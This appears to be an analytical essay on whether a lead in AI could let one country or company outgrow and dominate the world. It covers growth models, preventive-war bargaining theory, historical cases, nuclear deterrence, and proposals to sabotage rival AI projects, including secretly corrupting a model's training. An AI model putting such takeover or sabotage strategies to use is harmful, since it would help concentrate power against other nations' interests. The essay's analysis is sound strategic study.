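Large countries today don't grow faster than small ones just because they are large. One reason, which Davidson raises as the first objection to his own argument, is that countries that trade freely behave more like one economy. If the United States, with a quarter of world output, cut itself off, the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest this way. Davidson thinks the United States' lead in AI could take it past half, though the British precedent he uses gives only weak support.

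However, no country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which the United States would take a long time to replace. Davidson answers that if output everywhere fell to a third of its previous level when trade stopped, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If its output then doubled every year, it would return to its old level in about 19 months. The country might avoid the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to demand favourable terms.

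This answer assumes that a break in trade would hurt both sides about equally. Suppose the leader starts with 55% of world output, and the break cuts its output to a third but everyone else's only to a half. The leader would then have 45% of what remains and lose the race. With a majority this small, the outcome could depend on who makes a few essential machines.

### Would the technology stay at home?

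Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously than any other objection. He expects American AI to be most valuable when it works with factories, materials and people, most of which are outside the United States. For example, an American system might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots, and any robots they built, would then be in Germany. If several American companies competed to offer this service, German firms might even keep most of the profit.

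To stop this, the American government would have to forbid many sales its own companies wanted to make, and accept lower output at home. Davidson thinks this would take unusually good coordination. A small group that had seized power might manage this, or an alliance of democracies might do so by extending today's chip controls to keep advanced AI from authoritarian states.

If copying were as slow as Kokotajlo suggested in his exchange with Davidson, a six-month lead might be enough for a decisive advantage at 100 times the normal pace of progress. The United States currently seems to have about that lead over China, but AI is not progressing at that pace. Task lengths that double every four months are growing very quickly, but at that rate a lead of six and a half months amounts to a factor of three in task length, hardly the equivalent of tanks against cavalry. The argument also requires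 the burst of progress to reach factories and weapons before the follower's software catches up.

Davidson also considers a political objection. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. The partners might foresee this and refuse to start. He doesn't find the objection very strong, because a shared ideology might hold an alliance together, and a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

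A leader that outgrew everyone else would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others would begin to catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space first. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country with 90% of world output could secure 90% of an economy vastly larger than today's. He leaves open whether the leader could take more than its share.

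### Economists' doubts

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect such AI to speed up growth much. His argument largely depends on their being wrong, because if every country grows at the same constant percentage, a country with a quarter of world output keeps that share.

One reason for doubt is that ideas become harder to find. Another is that a few scarce inputs could hold back an economy even if AI did nearly everything else. Research may also take time that extra workers can't save, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report on this point by Phil Trammell, an economist and one of Cunningham's co-authors, who argues that such limits could delay explosive progress even after AI has fully automated research.

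These are reasons to expect a slower or later acceleration, but they don't rule one out. The past record comes from economies in which the number of workers grew slowly regardless of investment, a constraint that Davidson supposes AI would remove. But his equation can hold only for a time, because real growth eventually levels off. In the two-country example, the larger country is only three times as productive as the smaller if growth levels off after five years.

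### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks a single company probably couldn't outgrow the world, but he finds the idea surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might automate its research before anyone else, use its lead to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips, and then lobby for rules that held its competitors back. It might even sabotage them. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality.

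The company would still own very few factories and machines. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, far more than any company could buy. Davidson imagines that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital that can reproduce itself and has nine months before a rival catches up. If the capital doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion, more than everyone else's combined. But he estimated that such capital would initially double about once a year. At that rate, the company would need more than eight years to overtake everyone else, far longer than any measured lead in AI.

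Davidson later became more optimistic about the company's chances, because he thought the race should start after a software explosion, when much better AI might design machines that reproduce faster. A company also has an advantage over a country because its managers can refuse any sale that would give away its technology. But the company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which looks difficult to get with several companies so close together. It would also be building industrial power that it could turn into military power, and Davidson expects its government to have very strong reasons to intervene.

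## Would a gradual rise give rivals time to stop it?

If a government would want to stop one of its own companies from outgrowing the rest of the world, foreign governments would want to even more. When the rise is gradual, they can see it coming and copy the technology, form an alliance or attack. A sudden jump might leave them no time to respond. This is probably the best remaining reason to think dominance requires a discontinuity.

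The argument assumes that rivals will resist if they have time. Research on preventive war, in which a state attacks a rising rival before it becomes too strong, gives some reason to doubt this.

### The peace a declining state expects

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that could foresee its result would both do better to agree on a similar division without fighting. One reason they sometimes fail to, the political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that a rising state can't commit itself to a bargain. It can promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger it will have good reason to demand more, and no world government can hold it to its word. The declining state may therefore attack while its chances are still good. According to Fearon, it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect its rival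 to attack.

In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise never to endanger Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there, and Austria would have had to accept it, so the promise was not worth making. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The fear did make them more willing to risk war.

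### How large a shift leads to war?

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition under which bargaining must fail. Two states divide a benefit every year. B is the present value of all the benefits to come, and M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each state could expect to gain by fighting in year t. The discount factor δ measures how much next year's benefit counts compared with this year's. If state 1 is rising, the states fight when

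δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is the shift in power from one year to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states together save by not fighting. The rising state can offer at most all of this year's benefit, plus whatever it will still be willing to give up once it is stronger. If the shift is larger than the surplus, the declining state does better by attacking than by accepting this offer.

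Suppose the benefit is worth 1 a year and each year counts 5% less than the one before, so the whole future is worth 20. War destroys a fifth of this and gives the remaining 16 to the winner. The declining state's chance of winning is 70% now but will eventually fall to 30%. Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 16, or 11.2, to the declining state. After the shift, the rising state can insist on 11.2 of the 20 and leave the declining state 8.8.

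If the whole shift happens within a year, the declining state can have this year's benefit of 1 and then 8.8 a year later, which is worth about 8.4 today. The total of 9.4 is less than 11.2, so it attacks. Powell's condition gives the same answer, because the shift is 5.8 and the surplus is 4. If the shift takes longer, the declining state can keep the whole benefit for more years:

| Length of the shift | Most the declining state can get from peace | Value of attacking now |
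|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 year | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| 4 years | 10.9 | 11.2 |
| 10 years | 13.3 | 11.2 |

The same total shift leads to war when it takes one year but not when it takes ten. When it takes four years, the first yearly step is worth only 1.3, far below the surplus of 4, but the declining state still does slightly better by attacking than by waiting. Powell's condition is therefore sufficient for war but not necessary, because a declining state can look further ahead than one year. Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow but persistent shifts can lead to preventive war, sometimes only after a delay.

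In this example, the shift has to take at least five years for peace to hold. If governments valued each year only 1% less than the one before, it would have to take about 24 years. A two-year AI takeoff would therefore count as sudden under this theory, even if no capability jumped. Whether peace holds depends on how fast power shifts compared with how far ahead governments look.

### More time and less reason

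In the ten-year case, the declining state has more opportunities to attack but less reason to do so in any given year, so attacking is never better than waiting. It still ends up just as weak as in the one-year case.

Powell also describes a model of Fearon's in which one state demands territory piece by piece and grows stronger with each piece. If small concessions cause only small shifts in power, the other state gives way every time. The other state may fight when the next piece contains something like a mountain pass, whose loss would change the military balance at once. Powell adds that the change has to be fairly large if war destroys a fixed share of the prize. When the states are patient and war destroys a fifth of the prize, gaining the pass must raise the rising state's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

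In these models, a jump makes resistance more likely if the declining state sees it coming. If nobody foresees the jump, nobody can resist it beforehand. Someone who wanted to dominate others might therefore do best with a complete surprise or a very slow rise, and worst with a large jump that everyone expected.

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that few changes in power are large and fast enough to create a serious danger of preventive war. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* illustrates their argument with the gradual economic rise of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. The United States never treated it as a military threat, though it must also have helped that both countries were American allies. Debs and Monteiro think the dangerous shifts mostly come from deliberate military programmes, such as attempts to build nuclear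 weapons. If rivals can see such a programme clearly, the threat of attack may deter a state from starting it. War is more likely when rivals can't be sure what the state is doing.

The theory leaves out the peaceful ways a declining state can use its time. Such a state can copy its rival's technology, as Japan did after 1853, or build up its own forces. Neither response requires leaders to decide that now is the time to fight, so these are probably the main ways slow change helps rivals.

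### Proposals to attack the Soviet Union

The early Cold War is a good test because American officials expected a large shift in power and had a powerful weapon they could use before it happened. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, describes how seriously some of them considered attacking first. After atomic tests at Bikini in 1946, an official evaluation board advised that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence against atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked this advice for President Truman and agreed that he should consider changing strategy in this way.

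Some of the proposals were public. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, claimed he could destroy the Soviet Union's "five A-bomb nests in a week", and lost his post for saying so. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later famous for opposing nuclear weapons, publicly supported a form of preventive war in the late 1940s, as Perkins shows in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*.

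Time's *Background For War* (1950) gave arguments for and against attacking the Soviet Union. The argument for attacking was that American superiority would never be greater, because a couple of hundred Soviet bombs would be enough to ruin American industry however many the United States had. But bombing Soviet factories wouldn't destroy the bombs already made and hidden, which the magazine put at between 10 and 60. The real number was probably lower, though American leaders couldn't count on that. The Soviet army could also have taken western Europe in the meantime.

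Truman rejected preventive war, and it never became official policy. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a strategy paper of April 1950, acknowledged that the trend in American power was unfavourable, but proposed building up American strength instead of starting a war. A passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* says that Soviet bombs might create a disastrous situation in 1954, and proposes acting early so that this date is "pushed into the future".

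The bargaining theory can explain this restraint if war was expected to be destructive enough. If states are patient, Powell's condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the change in the chance of winning and d is the share of what is at stake that war destroys. If war destroys half, Δ would have to exceed 100 percentage points, which is impossible. A war in which the United States lost its allies in western Europe might well have come close to destroying that much.

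Cost may not be the whole explanation, though. *Historical Trends on Preemption* argues that the most important reason was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) claims that no democracy had ever started a preventive war against a rising challenger, although declining authoritarian governments often preferred to. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 makes that claim harder to defend today. Whatever the reason, the Soviet Union had years to build an arsenal, and the United States, the country best able to stop it, never tried to do so by force.

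### Do coalitions form in time?

Rivals who don't want to attack alone can form coalitions. The enemies of revolutionary and Napoleonic France formed seven between 1792 and 1815. Several failed because Napoleon could defeat their members separately. He beat Austria and Russia at Austerlitz in December 1805, and in October 1806 he crushed Prussia, which had stayed out of the earlier war. Russia, Prussia, Austria and Britain did not all fight him at once until 1813, after he had lost most of an army in Russia. The coalitions eventually defeated France, but it took them more than twenty years and some luck.

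Coalitions did much worse in ancient China. The state of Qin began a programme of legal and military reforms around 356 BC and grew stronger for more than a century, so its rivals had plenty of time to notice. They attacked it together several times, and in 247 BC they badly defeated a Qin army. But they also fought one another, and Qin bribed their officials and made separate deals with them. The last joint attack failed in 241 BC. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered its six main rivals one by one. Qi, the furthest from Qin, stayed out of the fighting until the others had fallen, then surrendered almost without a battle.

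Qi's choice not to help made some sense at each step, because the nearer states would be attacked first and Qi would gain from their resistance either way. A slow rise can make this problem worse, since every state has a reason to wait for another to act. Qin dominated only its own region, but it did so without a sudden jump and against rivals who had more than a century of warning.

Jack Levy and William Thompson, in "Balancing on Land and at Sea" (2010), found that European great powers tended to ally against the strongest land power but not against the strongest sea power. A country that seems to want trade more than territory provokes less resistance. No coalition of great powers formed against the United States after 1991 either, although it accounted for more than a third of the world's military spending. A lead in AI might look more like sea power at first, because it would make money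 for its owner and provide cheap services to everyone else.

### What nuclear weapons change

The Zulu kingdom could destroy a British army in the field, but it couldn't threaten London. A modern great power with second-strike capability can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, so it can destroy its enemy's cities even if it loses every battle. This is the main reason the colonial wars are a poor guide to conflict between today's great powers.

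In an ordinary war, greater superiority usually means a better chance of winning or fewer losses. Against a nuclear power, an attacker gains little from greater superiority until it can destroy or intercept almost every weapon. Suppose the defender has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each, independently of the others. The attacker then has only a 60% chance of sinking all ten, and would need a 99% chance against each to raise that to 90%. By one estimate, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be catastrophic.

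Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave that estimate in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. They point out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give way on any issue over which Russia would risk nuclear war. They think AI could bring real dominance only if it let a state find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, disable the networks that control them, or stop the missiles in flight.

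### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI could make any government nearly certain of success. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI might pick out faint signals by combining data from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. On land, the defender could put up netting, build decoys or drive its mobile launchers faster. Many of these measures need no advanced technology.

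Nobody could rehearse the attack against the real target, so a president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons relying on an AI system's report that it had located all the rival's weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explains that Edward Geist goes further, arguing that AI may help the side that is hiding because it is useful for deception as well as surveillance.

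Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker's rival can add missiles for less than the attacker spends to stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles stayed at $1 million, the attacker could afford to outbuild its rival. He imagines large constellations of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More precise missiles could also use smaller warheads, which he thinks could reduce the deaths from a first strike to tens of thousands, a number governments might be more willing to accept.

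His figures support a weaker conclusion. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but his example assumes an interceptor that becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's. Even tenfold looks ambitious on his own evidence. At two rocket companies whose accounts he examined, direct production costs were 31 to 51% of spending, so if AI made all their research and administration free but left production alone, their costs would fall by a factor of two to three. The rest of the saving would have to come from the office work and overpriced components that, as he rightly says, are also part of production.

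Pimpale's argument assumes the leader can build much more cheaply than its rival for years, so a lead of a few months would probably not be enough. The argument doesn't require a sudden jump, because the rival's deterrent could gradually become worthless if the leader's costs fell steadily and the rival's didn't.

How much warning the rival got would depend on the method. Winter-Levy says the contest is between how fast AI gives one side an advantage and how fast other states adapt. A network of sensors across an ocean or a large missile defence would be visible long before it was ready. Better software for analysing existing satellite pictures might not be, so a rival could become vulnerable without knowing it, whether the software improved suddenly or just quickly. He adds that armed forces need time to test new technology and change their plans, which would slow the leader too.

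### Sabotage as a deterrent

A rival that expected to lose its deterrent might act before that happened. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to this case and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because that state couldn't credibly promise to restrain itself afterwards.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace instead. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They could start by spying and secretly corrupting a model's training, then attack power supplies or computer networks, and as a last resort bomb data centres. Since every state would expect this, none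 would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already roughly in this position, and they suggest building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Covert sabotage is less destructive than war, so d in Powell's model is lower and even a small shift in power could be worth stopping. Rivals might therefore sabotage a gradual rise that they would never fight a war over. But Powell assumes that fighting settles the dispute permanently, while sabotage usually only delays the rise. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. Copies of an AI model are also much easier to hide than centrifuges.

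Peter Wildeford argues in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that governments can't easily tell how close a rival's project is to superintelligence, and can't be confident that an attack would stop it. If Debs and Monteiro are right about military programmes, this uncertainty is dangerous, because a state might think its own project could escape notice, or might attack a rival's project that was no threat.

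Smooth progress makes it harder to agree on a red line. The share of Anthropic's research that its AI led rose steeply during 2026, but no month was an obvious moment for China to act. A state could set an arbitrary limit on computing power, but its rival might reasonably doubt that the state would risk a war over a project slightly above the limit. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), wants the line drawn well before AI can rapidly improve itself, since there may be no time to react afterwards. Pimpale thinks sabotage works only if it comes early, because by the time the lead is large, the leader will already have trained the AI it needs.

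An early attack would be hard to justify because the threat would still be uncertain, but a later one might have to be more violent. Pimpale expects direct attacks on data centres or researchers to start wars. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 without starting a major war, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both do.
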